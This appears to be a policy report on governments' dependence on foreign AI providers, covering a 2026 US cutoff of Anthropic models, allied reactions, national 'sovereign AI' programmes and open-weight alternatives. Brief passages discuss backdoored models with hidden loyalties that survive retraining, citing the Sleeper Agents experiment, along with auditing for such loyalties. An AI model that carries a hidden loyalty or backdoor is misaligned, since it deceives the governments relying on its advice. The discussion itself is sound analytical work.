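The best-documented loss of access by a government user was at the US National Security Agency, and it resulted from a US order aimed at foreigners. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (Defense One, 2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that some of the agency's analysts lost access to Mythos 5, a cybersecurity tool, though the agency could perhaps still use earlier versions under prior arrangements.

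By then, Project Glasswing had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of critical infrastructure. Its American members were the first to get Mythos 5 back. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government on access for its international partners. The next day it announced that it had restored both models.

No foreign ministry appears to have described publicly what it lost. The loss was probably small, because Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days and few ministries could have built anything important on it. Those that used Opus 4.8 could continue as before. The episode shows that the US government can cut off its allies within hours, but not how much damage a cutoff could do, since losing a model that a ministry had used for a year would be much worse.

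A ministry may also be slow to notice which of its systems have stopped working. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether their internal tools, agents and suppliers' software called either model indirectly. Officials might not know, for instance, that a planning tool they use from a local contractor sends its requests to an American model.

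### How allies reacted

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, met in the French town of Evian three days after the order. At his closing press conference, President Emmanuel Macron agreed that democracies had to keep the most advanced models away from authoritarian regimes. But he said "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies" (Macron, 2026, transcript of *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). He announced that ministers would meet in September to work on common standards and cooperation on security.

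Macron was blunter elsewhere, calling the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, though he welcomed American recognition of the danger (WOKV (2026), in *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI*, an Associated Press report). He also appealed to Washington's commercial interest, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment (Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

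India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, attended as a guest. In remarks published by PMIndia, he said that "Democratic nations should have access to such AI models" to protect their critical infrastructure. He did not mention the United States or the order. His argument was about cyberattacks, and he did not ask for access to models for diplomatic or military advice.

Other leaders avoided criticising Washington. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with the US government and said that Europe also had to catch up. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best models, and she praised American efforts to make companies release them responsibly. All these governments wanted access to the models restored,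 which gave them a reason to avoid offending Washington.

French ministers spoke more freely at home. Economy Minister Roland Lescure, answering Albertini's National Assembly question *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*, called the order a thunderbolt that might hurt the country that had issued it, since American companies had also lost access to the model. He said France should depend only on itself in areas such as defence. Answering Midy's *Accès à Fable 5*, he described the model as potentially very useful but extremely dangerous if someone used it against France or cut France off from it. The government added €650 million to a national investment programme, some of it for French AI.

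The G7 leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. They adopted nine joint statements in Evian, but none of those Macron listed was specifically about access to AI models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. The controls ended two weeks later because of an agreement between Anthropic and the US government, and Lutnick could still reimpose them. Allied pressure may have helped, but no official has said so.

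### Starlink and the International Criminal Court

Ukraine's armed forces have relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. That September, Ukrainian sea drones heading for the Russian fleet in Crimea lost their connection. Elon Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that Starlink had never covered the area and that he had refused an urgent request to activate it. Isaacson then corrected his account. In July 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had also ordered a shutdown over parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In either version of the Crimean episode, a company's owner affected a foreign military operation without an order from his government.

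The United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court in February 2025, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. That May, the Associated Press reported that the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said that it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Who decided to disconnect him remains disputed. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court whom the United States also sanctioned, can no longer use American digital services.

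For strategic advice, the court's case is a more worrying precedent than the Fable 5 order. Washington restricted Fable 5 because of what the model might help people do, but sanctioned the court's officials for their decisions. A foreign ministry could face the same risk if it made a decision the US government strongly opposed.

### A stop, a delay and a threat

Cutting off supply is the most visible way for a home state to use this power, but it can also delay the newest models or merely threaten a cutoff. Losing an established model does the most damage when it happens without warning in a crisis, because the ministry has no time to test a replacement. The Fable 5 order came without warning but not during a crisis, and it left the older models running.

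A delay harms a foreign ministry less than a cutoff does, because the ministry keeps the model it has. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. If new versions kept arriving at that pace and the ministry got each one 30 days late, it would be a version behind 36 per cent of the time (30 days out of every 84). Trump's executive order lets companies give the US government up to 30 days of early access. That access is for testing, but if US officials could also use the models to prepare for negotiations, they would have better advice than their foreign counterparts about a third of the time.

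A provider may also withhold a model without being ordered to. Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, though it reportedly gave access to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. The evidence for such a shift is thin, because Anthropic has not confirmed its reasons and OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra only a week earlier. Whatever the reason for a delay, a testing body that gets a model late has less time to look for problems before its government starts using it.

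A threat can work even if nobody carries it out. In February 2025, Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine to sign a minerals deal. Musk called the report false, and Ukraine kept the service. If the report is right, Ukraine had to negotiate knowing that its army might lose its communications, while the United States gave up very little by making the threat.

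How much a ministry would concede to a threat depends on how likely it thinks a cutoff is and how much a cutoff would cost. If it puts the chance at 10 per cent and the cost at $60 million, it should give up no more than $6 million to avoid the risk. Such a threat could secure a small concession on a purchase but is unlikely to change foreign policy. In a war, however, the same cutoff might cost the country billions, and then even a 1 per cent chance could influence the ministry's decisions. The foreign government need not make the threat explicit, because a ministry that remembers June 2026 already knows that a cutoff is possible.

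### What restrains the home state

A home state that stops supply loses sales and may lose influence as customers move elsewhere. Suppose foreign customers are worth V dollars a year to it in profits and influence, and a stop permanently drives away a share d of them. If the state discounts future losses at a rate r, the stop costs it dV/r, so it should stop supply only if it gains more than that. The table shows this cost for V = $10 billion and r = 10 per cent, along with the cost to a government that cares only about its last two years in office. All the figures are invented for illustration.

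| Action | Share of customers lost for good | Cost over the long run | Cost within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly cutting off one ally | 5% | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Delaying new models by a few weeks | 0.2% | $200 million | $40 million |
| Threatening an ally in private, with a 5% chance that the threat leaks and drives away 2% | 0.1% (expected) | $100 million | $20 million |

A home state should therefore rarely cut off an ally, but it has much less reason to avoid delays and private threats. A government close to an election may give less weight to the long-run damage, especially if companies bear most of it.

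Satellite navigation shows how much a supplier can lose in the long run. According to University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), which describes a white paper by two of the university's researchers, the possibility of losing the American GPS signal was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo. Russia revived its system and China built another. But a satellite system takes many years to build, and an AI alternative has to keep improving after it is built, so the United States may be able to use its lead for a long time before rivals catch up.

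Customers can also turn to existing Chinese models. RUSI argues that restrictions on American models push developing countries towards Chinese open-weight ones, which they can run themselves. Using restrictions too freely may therefore deprive the US government of both the power to cut these countries off and the ability to learn what they ask by giving orders to an American provider.

Anthropic's own losses also mattered in June. The company was preparing to go public, and Bove notes that the risk of another shutdown could hurt those plans. American businesses and agencies had also lost access to the models. The Next Web reports that several outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear of foreign competition, though this is their analysis, not the official explanation. The controls lasted only 18 days, which suggests that a government finds it hard to keep a leading model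 away from its own economy.

Foreign customers should not rely too much on that restraint. The order hurt Americans because Anthropic had no quick way to tell them from foreigners. A provider that verified its customers' identity and country could cut off a single foreign ministry without interrupting service to anyone else, and the home state would then lose little beyond that ministry's contract and some trust abroad. The list of approved organisations on 26 June was a step in this direction, and a "trusted partners" scheme would be another, because the government could later remove an ally from the list.

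The researchers at Surrey recommend that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Washington could still break such a guarantee, but that would give other allies with similar guarantees reason to doubt theirs. An agreement would help most if it required advance notice, since even 30 days would let a ministry move its urgent work to another model before losing access to the first.

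## National models and how much independence they buy

A government that does not want to rely on foreign guarantees can try to build a model that no foreign order can stop. By mid-2026, governments in 67 countries had backed 184 "sovereign AI" projects, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Only about a third develop or adapt models, and most of the others build data centres or give researchers access to computing power. In February, four months before the Fable 5 order, CNAS (2026) noted that many of these countries were hedging against the possibility that Washington would restrict access or use their dependence as leverage.

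### The parts of a sovereign model

A sovereign model has at least seven parts, and a state can control some of them without controlling the others.

| Part | Usual supplier outside the US and China | Exposure that domestic control reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, whose chips come mostly from Taiwan | Stoppage, over several years |
| Data centres | Domestic telecoms companies or American cloud companies | Observation and sudden stoppage |
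| Starting weights | Meta, Google, Mistral or Alibaba, unless the developer trains from scratch | Slant, hidden loyalties and licence terms |
| Training data | The public web, plus national archives | Slant |
| Tuning | The national developer | Slant, and refusals the state does not want |
| Staff | Domestic universities and companies | All four, because staff test, repair and update the model |
| Operating control | The ministry, a contractor or a cloud company | Observation, terms and stoppage |

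Chips are the hardest part to produce at home. Nvidia supplies them for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in CNAS's index, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. France's "sovereign" Rhea1 processor is made in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *Made in Taiwan, sovereign in Europe* (2026).

Chips already in the country would keep working under an American export ban, though a ministry could not expand or replace its computers. An order to a hosted provider, by contrast, could end the service the same evening. A state with a domestic data centre full of Nvidia chips would therefore lose capacity gradually rather than all at once. This is probably the largest gain from domestic computing, and a state can have it without training its own model.

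Keeping a ministry's questions in a domestic data centre protects them only if nobody abroad can access them. In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) distinguish data localisation from data sovereignty. Data localisation requires companies to store data in the country, but a foreign company may still have access to it. Data sovereignty also requires control over the systems that process the data.

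A developer can train a model from scratch or take another company's finished weights and train them further on local text. The second method is much cheaper, but the new model keeps most of what the old one learned, including any slant. It might also keep a hidden loyalty, since later training failed to remove the backdoors in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. Of the 25 model projects that disclose a base model to CNAS, 14 used Meta's Llama. Chinese bases are becoming more common. Kazakhstan built its national model with help from the Chinese company 01.AI, reportedly on a proprietary Chinese base.

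A national programme can also change the base model it builds on. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) reports that Singapore spent about $52 million on SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. The developers trained the first version from scratch, then built the second on Llama and a third on Google's Gemma. CNAS now lists Singapore among the countries that use Alibaba's Qwen. With the move to Llama, SEA-LION inherited a foreign developer's choices, and each later change replaced them with another foreign developer's.

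Local training data can correct some of what a model inherits, but it is scarce. Taiwan's digital ministry, MODA, has collected more than 1.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of Taiwanese text for training. South Korea's SK Telecom trained one model on about 10 trillion, more than 6,000 times as many. A national collection is large enough to adapt a model, but training a large one from scratch still requires text from the web. In 2023 a model from Taiwan's national academy gave the date of National Day as 1 October, the date of China's. The developers blamed hallucination and unexpected uses, though Chavez thinks Chinese training data probably contributed.

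Singh and Sengupta point out that a model that starts without foreign dependence can gradually acquire it after release through updates, further tuning and connections to outside services. A ministry that holds a model's weights but has no staff able to retrain it will eventually need someone else to supply a new version.

Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consulting company Accenture, also propose a sovereignty index. It is a weighted sum of four scores between 0 and 1, for data, computing, models and "norms" (local languages and values). Spending x on a part gives it a score of 1 − e^(−ax). If a is 1 and x is in billions of dollars, the first billion brings the score to 0.63 and the second adds only 0.23. The model score also gets a bonus proportional to the data score times the computing score, because a developer can do little with only one of them. The index may help a finance ministry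 divide a budget, but it is a poor guide to whether a country could withstand a stoppage. With equal weights, a country that scores 0 on computing and 0.9 on everything else still gets 0.675, although it cannot run its model.

### Five programmes

| Programme | Starting weights | Size (parameters) | Known computing power | Documented defence or foreign-policy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan: TAIDE | Llama, later Google's Gemma 3 | 12 billion | Nvidia H100 chips at a national centre | None |
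| Switzerland: Apertus | From scratch | 8 billion and 70 billion | Up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in a public supercomputer | None |
| France: Mistral | The company's own | Varies by model | Private, plus public supercomputers for French developers | Agreement with the armed forces |
| India: Sarvam | From scratch | Up to 105 billion | 4,096 subsidised Nvidia H100 chips | None |
| South Korea: SK Telecom's A.X | From scratch | 688 billion | Up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for the previous version | Military tender for a command system |

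Parameters are the individual weights in a model. More of them usually make it more capable, though training matters as well.

**Taiwan.** The Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE) dates from 2023 and was meant partly to give Taiwan an alternative to Chinese chatbots. Chavez puts its budget at $7.4 million, but Taipei Times (2023) reported NT$2 billion to NT$3 billion, or about $65 million to $98 million. The larger figure may cover more than the model itself.

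The first TAIDE models were versions of Llama trained further on Taiwanese government and media text. TAIDE now also offers a model built on Gemma 3. *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline*, a copy of the project's timeline, dates the latest version to February 2026. TAIDE thus relies on American weights to reduce a Chinese slant. This makes sense for questions about Taiwan's status, but it does little for a ministry that wants independent advice about the US government.

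The head of Taiwan's national computing centre told OCAC News that TAIDE was never supposed to replace ChatGPT. According to MODA, more than 30 agencies use the government's trial platform, which offers TAIDE alongside ChatGPT, Gemini and other models. Thian's *Taiwan's experience getting a local-language AI past the classroom door* describes one documented use, a chatbot with which pupils at a primary school in Tainan practise Taiwanese and English. There is no documented use of TAIDE for strategic advice.

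Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released the Apertus model in September 2025. They published its weights, training data and training methods, so auditors can examine it more thoroughly than most commercial models. This helps them look for hidden loyalties, which are easier to find in training records than by questioning the model.

CNAS reports that the canton of Ticino tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and that the tuned model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout. Scout is an old model, so this is weak evidence of how the tuned model compares with current ones. The canton still has a useful tool and does not have to show its documents to anyone, but no Swiss ministry is known to use Apertus for strategic advice.

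**France.** France relies on a private company, Mistral, which develops models from scratch. The government supported Mistral's fundraising in 2023 and has backed the company politically since. The government also spent about $44 million on 1,456 Nvidia chips for the Jean Zay supercomputer, which French researchers and companies can use. Other countries now build on Mistral's models, so France supplies AI as well as buying it.

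France has gone further than Taiwan, Switzerland or India in military use of national models. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the military access to Mistral's models on French infrastructure. CNAS also lists a French defence AI programme from 2025. Neither the agreement nor the programme shows that officers or diplomats ask the models what France should do in a crisis.

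**India** subsidises several developers instead of relying on one. The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about $1.14 billion, which pays for computing power as well as models. The IT ministry chose the start-up Sarvam to develop a home-grown foundation model (a general model that others can adapt) and gave the company subsidised use of Nvidia chips. Sarvam presented its models at a summit in Delhi in February 2026.

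Sarvam sells voice assistants that understand Indian languages and process speech on Indian servers. This limits what foreigners can observe, but there is no documented use of its models for strategic advice. Singh and Sengupta warned in late 2025 that India was paying for the inputs to a sovereign model without a coordinated way to manage the models after release.

South Korea began a competition in June 2025 to build a model that performs at least 95 per cent as well as the world's best. Three of the original five teams remain, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, and the government expects to choose two finalists in February 2027. The government raised its support to about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips in the second half of 2026, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026).

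The Korean military comes closest of the five to buying a domestic strategic adviser. In July 2026 the defence ministry invited bids to build a command-and-control system around a language model. Two groups of Korean companies competed for the work, one led by the arms maker LIG and the other by its rival Hanwha (강, 2026, *'국방 특화 LLM' 사업 승자는…LIG·삼성SDS 컨소 vs 한화·네이버클라우드 컨소 격돌*). Hanwha's partner, Naver Cloud, had dropped out of the national competition in January after failing the first evaluation.

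In *네이버는 지휘통제, SKT는 특화 LLM···IT 기업의 '국방 AI' 출사표*, 유 (2026) writes that AI systems for command and control would analyse battlefield information and support commanders' decisions. Korean companies see an opening because security and data rules make it hard for the military to use foreign AI. But a tender shows what the military wants, not what its commanders already use. Strategic advice also includes whether to fight, a question mostly outside the scope of command and control.

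### How far national models are behind

Every national model trained from scratch lags far behind the best models, according to CNAS. About two-thirds of the national models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion.

In August 2026 South Korea's science ministry announced that all four models then in the competition had scored above 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several general tests. The best, Motif 3, scored 47, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China. In November, Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. On these figures, Motif 3 reached 72 per cent of the leading score, and the weakest of the four may have reached only about half, against a target of 95 per cent. The comparison is rough because the scores are three months apart and the index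 changes over time.

The ministry then eliminated Motif, mainly because evaluators thought its model less practical to use. A different team came first in each of the three parts of the evaluation (benchmarks, expert assessments and user ratings), so which national model is "best" depends on the measure used.

Computing power explains much of the gap. SK Telecom trained the previous version of its model, A.X K1, on between 1,024 and 1,536 chips for about 73 days, or about 93,000 chip-days at an average of 1,280 chips. In 2024, xAI had 100,000 comparable chips in a single data centre, enough to do the same computing in about a day. LG AI Research's co-head has said that small models alone cannot close the gap and that building much larger ones was unavoidable (안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*).

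The foreign models that national projects are trying to match also keep improving. In August a vice minister said that the Korean teams had narrowed the gap. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that by October the government had conceded that progress abroad, particularly Anthropic's Mythos, had changed the situation. The government now plans a second programme to build a true frontier model, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) from March 2027.

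None of these scores measures strategic advice. General tests mostly contain problems in mathematics, programming and science with known answers, and a model can do well on them and still be bad at judging whether an ally will honour a treaty. The CFPD benchmark tests strategic choices but has no correct answers. Forecasting questions come closer because events eventually show which answers were right, but there seems to be no published forecasting comparison of these five countries' models with the American ones. A ministry would have to run its own comparison, using past decisions that could not have appeared in the models' training data.

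The limited evidence does not suggest that building a model domestically keeps it free of foreign slant. The South Korean model Solar Pro 4 ranked just behind the Chinese models in Ozerov's test, and its maker, Upstage, is one of the three companies left in the country's competition.

### What a weaker adviser costs

A ministry may have to choose between a strong foreign model that is slanted and a weak national one that is not. As in the earlier example of accidental slant, a model's expected squared error is the square of its average slant, b, plus the variance of its deviation. If the foreign model's deviation has a variance of 0.01 and the national model's has a variance of 0.04, the foreign model has the smaller expected squared error as long as

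b² + 0.01 < 0.04,

which means as long as b is below 0.17. That is a large slant on a scale from 0 to 1. If the national model improves until its variance is 0.0144, the limit falls to 0.066. A state that closes most of the gap therefore needs to suspect only a modest slant before it prefers its own model.

This comparison gives every question equal weight, which favours the foreign model. A hidden loyalty might distort that model's advice only on rare questions, such as one about a blockade. The ministry might reasonably use the foreign model for most of its work and the national one for subjects in which the provider's home state has a strong interest.

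A state could also use both models on the same question. If the foreign model has a slant of 0.05 and the two models' deviations are independent, the best weighted average has an expected squared error of 0.0095, compared with 0.0125 for the foreign model alone. The national model helps even though it is much weaker. But if the deviations have a correlation of 0.5, the error falls only to 0.0123. Deviations may well be that correlated in models that learned from the same web pages or from each other's weights.

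A rival's better adviser can hurt a state even if the state's own advice has not got worse. Suppose two governments negotiate ten trade quotas, and each makes the only offer in five of them. The other side accepts any offer within its limit and otherwise walks away, which would cost both governments far more than a poor deal. Each government can misjudge the other's limit by up to $10 million in either direction, so to avoid a walkout it asks for $10 million less than it thinks it could get. On average, each government gives away $10 million per offer, or $50 million over its five offers, and receives the same amount from the other's offers.

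If one government then gets a model that cuts its largest error to $4 million, it gives away only $20 million but still receives $50 million. The other government is $30 million worse off than before, although its own adviser is just as accurate. It could recover the loss by getting an equally good model.

How realistic this is depends on what limits the quality of the advice. A stronger model should estimate the other side's position better if that position can be worked out from trade statistics and past speeches. But if the position depends on what a president decided last night, neither model will have that information, and a good spy would be more useful than either. Many government tasks involve no rival. Ticino, for example, loses nothing if a neighbouring canton translates its own documents slightly better.

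### Sovereignty as a product

Many governments buy "sovereign AI" from foreign companies instead of building it. Meinhardt and colleagues examined what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell under that name, along with the products of smaller companies around the world. They found that the big companies' offerings give customers more control over computing, data and local adaptation, but "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence".

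Nvidia sells complete data centres that it calls AI factories. By June 2026 it had led or supported such projects in 25 countries, usually with a local telecoms operator. The operator runs the machines, so the arrangement can keep a ministry's questions from American cloud companies. It also ties the country to Nvidia, because moving to a competitor's chips would mean rewriting a lot of software. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue.

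OpenAI had 18 country initiatives under way, about half of which involved Stargate, its data-centre programme. Running OpenAI's model in a domestic data centre may make a state's use of it harder to observe, but it does not change the model's slant or the terms of use, because OpenAI still trains the model and decides who may use it. The plans can also fall through. OpenAI shelved its Stargate project in Britain on its own initiative, which set back the country's plans for sovereign AI.

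The smaller companies that Meinhardt and colleagues looked at also all depend on foreign suppliers for something important, such as Nvidia's designs, Taiwanese manufacturing, Microsoft's cloud or a foreign model. Sovereign Australia AI, for example, offers data centres and models for Australia but uses Nvidia chips. Most of these companies call a system "sovereign" because of where it runs and whose law governs it, even if its parts are foreign.

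The survey relies on public information and covers only the best-known offerings of the five large companies, so it cannot show how common each kind of dependence is. Stanford HAI, which published it, has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the researchers, James Landay, is a consultant to Google. These ties make the main finding more credible, since it undercuts the companies' marketing. They give more reason for caution about the survey's advice that governments will have to accept some dependence on American providers, though CNAS reaches much the same conclusion.

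### Whether building is worth the money

Supporters of national models make four main arguments, and these hold up unequally well.

A national model can strengthen a government's bargaining position by giving it an alternative if a provider offers bad terms. In a dispute with a single American company, the best alternative is usually another American company's model, so a weaker national model adds no bargaining power unless it is so much easier to switch to that this makes up for its lower quality. A national model matters more when one American order binds all the American providers, since the alternative might otherwise be a Chinese model or nothing.

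A better reason to build a national model is the skills people gain from it. People who have trained a model, even a mediocre one, know how to test a foreign model, notice changes in a new version and tell whether a supplier's explanation makes sense. In *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), an industry official credits the Korean competition with enlarging the country's pool of talent. A government can get this benefit from a fairly small programme, provided some of the people it trains later work for the state.

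National developers can also serve languages that large companies neglect. Singapore's first SEA-LION models were far weaker overall than GPT-4, but they were better at recognising the emotional tone of text in Southeast Asian languages. An intelligence agency could use that ability when reading its neighbours' newspapers. The advantage is unlikely to extend to strategic judgement, which requires much more than fluency.

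The last argument is that a national model would still work if foreign supply stopped. This is insurance, and a government can estimate how bad a cutoff would have to be to justify the cost. If a programme costs K and has a probability p of being needed during its useful life, it pays for itself as insurance only if it would reduce the damage by at least K/p. The table uses an invented probability of 5 per cent.

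| Programme | Cost | Damage it would have to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| TAIDE, lower estimate | $7.4 million | $148 million |
| TAIDE, highest estimate | $98 million | $2.0 billion |
| IndiaAI Mission | $1.14 billion | $23 billion |
| South Korea's planned frontier programme | $3.5 billion | $70 billion |

The last figure is roughly 4 per cent of South Korea's annual output. A cutoff as short and limited as the one in June would not do that much damage, but a long one in wartime might. The calculation understates the benefits of the Indian and South Korean programmes, which should produce trained people and useful products even if no cutoff ever comes. It also understates their cost, because it counts the cost only once, and a model that nobody renews soon becomes a poor substitute.

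Korean critics doubt that the country can afford two programmes. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to abandon the first national model as soon as the frontier programme produces a better one. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to state its exact goal, because the frontier will have moved by next year, and to avoid paying for the same datasets twice. Tabassi (2026) writes in *Is AI sovereignty possible?* that sovereign AI can turn into protectionism or leave governments with investments nobody uses.

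Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon defends both programmes. Bae argues that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI could become much wider, but that industry does not need a huge model for every task, and a smaller one can be cheaper, faster and more secure. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, disagrees about specialised models, at least for defence, and warned at a seminar in July that building one for each field could set the country's AI back (이 (2026), in *국방 AI, 모델만으론 안 돼…초지능·파트너십 필요*). Upstage develops general models, so Kim has a commercial reason to say so. But the warning fits strategic advice better than Bae's argument does, because advice on a crisis draws on economics, history, law and military affairs at once. A specialised model may still be enough to sort reports or translate cables.

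Most countries would therefore get more from domestic computers, a small expert team and models adapted to particular tasks than from trying to match the leading companies. Britain has more or less accepted this. The policy institute Chatham House judges wholly home-grown capabilities unrealistic for the country, and the government's plan combines public computers, private ones in Britain and others abroad. South Korea has a better case for trying to match the leaders because it has large electronics companies and a stronger starting point, though even its frontier programme is likely to depend on American chip designs.

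### A national company's own interests

A domestic developer can also slant its system's advice. LIG and Hanwha, which lead the two groups competing to build South Korea's command system, make missiles and artillery. If a commander asks the system which weapon suits a target, or a ministry asks it what to buy, the developer has a financial interest in the answer. Nothing suggests that either company would exploit this, but the military should test for bias as it would with a foreign supplier, by swapping the weapons makers' names in a question and checking whether the advice changes.

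The government's own influence is another risk. It funds the developer, supplies some of the training data and is often the developer's most important customer. The developer may therefore tune its model to agree with official policy without anyone asking it to. A minister who wants to know whether a plan is foolish might then get a franker answer from a foreign model, as long as the plan doesn't affect the provider or its home state.

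A national company can also take foreign investment or be sold abroad. Mistral's investors have included the Dutch company ASML and American firms such as Nvidia. In 2023, the German government supported fundraising by Aleph Alpha, a developer in Heidelberg. Less than three years later, the Canadian company Cohere agreed to acquire it, and both companies presented the deal as a step towards sovereign AI. A state can protect itself by reserving the right to block a sale and by keeping its own copy of the weights. The copy would keep working whoever owned the company, but the state might lose the engineers who know how to improve it.

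## Foreign open-weight models, several suppliers and contract protections

A state can reduce the risks of depending on an AI provider without training its own model. It can download a foreign open-weight model and keep its own copy, use several suppliers, or negotiate a contract that limits what a provider may do. Each option costs far less than training a model, and a government can combine them.

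### Foreign weights on the state's own computers

Once a ministry has installed an open-weight model on its own hardware, the developer can neither switch the model off nor read the prompts. The weights can't send data by themselves, but the software around them might, and so might an AI agent with internet access, so the ministry should still keep the system off outside networks. Chatham House considers foreign open models significantly better for middle powers than foreign proprietary ones, though it warns that they may still create dependence.

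A foreign ministry could obtain the hardware needed to run a large open-weight model. Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, on 29 October 2026. The standard version runs on eight Nvidia B300 chips and a compressed version on four GB300s (Cornelißen, *Mistral Large 4*, 2026). Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, is about the same size, at 1.1 trillion parameters, but Amazon optimised it for its own chips. TechCrunch doubted that it would be easy to run elsewhere at first (quoted in Slashdot, *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'*, 2026).

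Downloading a model does not remove its slant or any hidden loyalty, but the ministry can inspect the weights for both and retrain the model on questions where it finds a slant.

An open-weight model's licence still sets some terms. Amazon's licence for Ergo lets anyone run, modify and redistribute the model without a fee, subject to an acceptable use policy, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Mistral's licence for Large 4 allows free internal use, but a company that sells hosted access to the model needs a separate licence, whatever its size. Amazon requires a separate agreement only from hosts whose revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months, and the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 has a similar threshold. A ministry can therefore run Large 4 itself without anyone's permission, but if it hires a local company to run the model, that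 company may need a separate licence from Mistral.

The ministry also depends on the developer to keep publishing weights. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through hosted access, although both companies had published the weights of earlier models. Meta has since released an open version of Muse Spark, but it was not obliged to. Companies publish weights for commercial reasons that can change. Amazon, for example, may hope that customers who like Ergo will pay Amazon to host it.

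Mistral has observed that Large 4 could make cyberattacks easier, and it plans to strengthen the safeguards over the coming months. Cornelißen points out that anyone who runs the weights independently gets those improvements only by installing a new version.

A model's home state can't delete copies that foreigners already have, but it can make them awkward to use, and so can a third country. The Rundown AI cites a WIRED report of possible US restrictions on Chinese AI companies. If the US imposed them, an ally that had built its analysis on a Chinese model might face pressure from Washington to remove it, even though the model still worked.

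### How far behind the open models are

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones as the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. Those lags go back to 1 September and 9 June, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5 respectively. If the lags were measured from those releases, Ergo, which anyone can now download, is roughly as capable as Fable 5, the model that the US government barred foreigners from using in June.

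Most other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, but six to seven months for hacking ability in October 2026. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026.

The choice of test explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. A developer can train a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide for a ministry, whose own questions are also private.

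The table compares the main open models with Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest closed ones. The general scores come from the October Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, as reported by Cornelißen and by Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. These scores use version 5 of the index, so they may not be comparable with South Korea's August scores. The other two columns come from Amazon (2026).

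| Model | Developer's country | General index | Amazon's private coding test (%) | Professional work (Elo rating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 55 | 58.6 | 1672 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 32 | 44.3 | 1498 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 32 | No score | No score |
| Ergo | United States | No score | 65.4 | 1615 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 26 | 39.4 | 1347 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | United States | 58 | 85.3 | 1797 |

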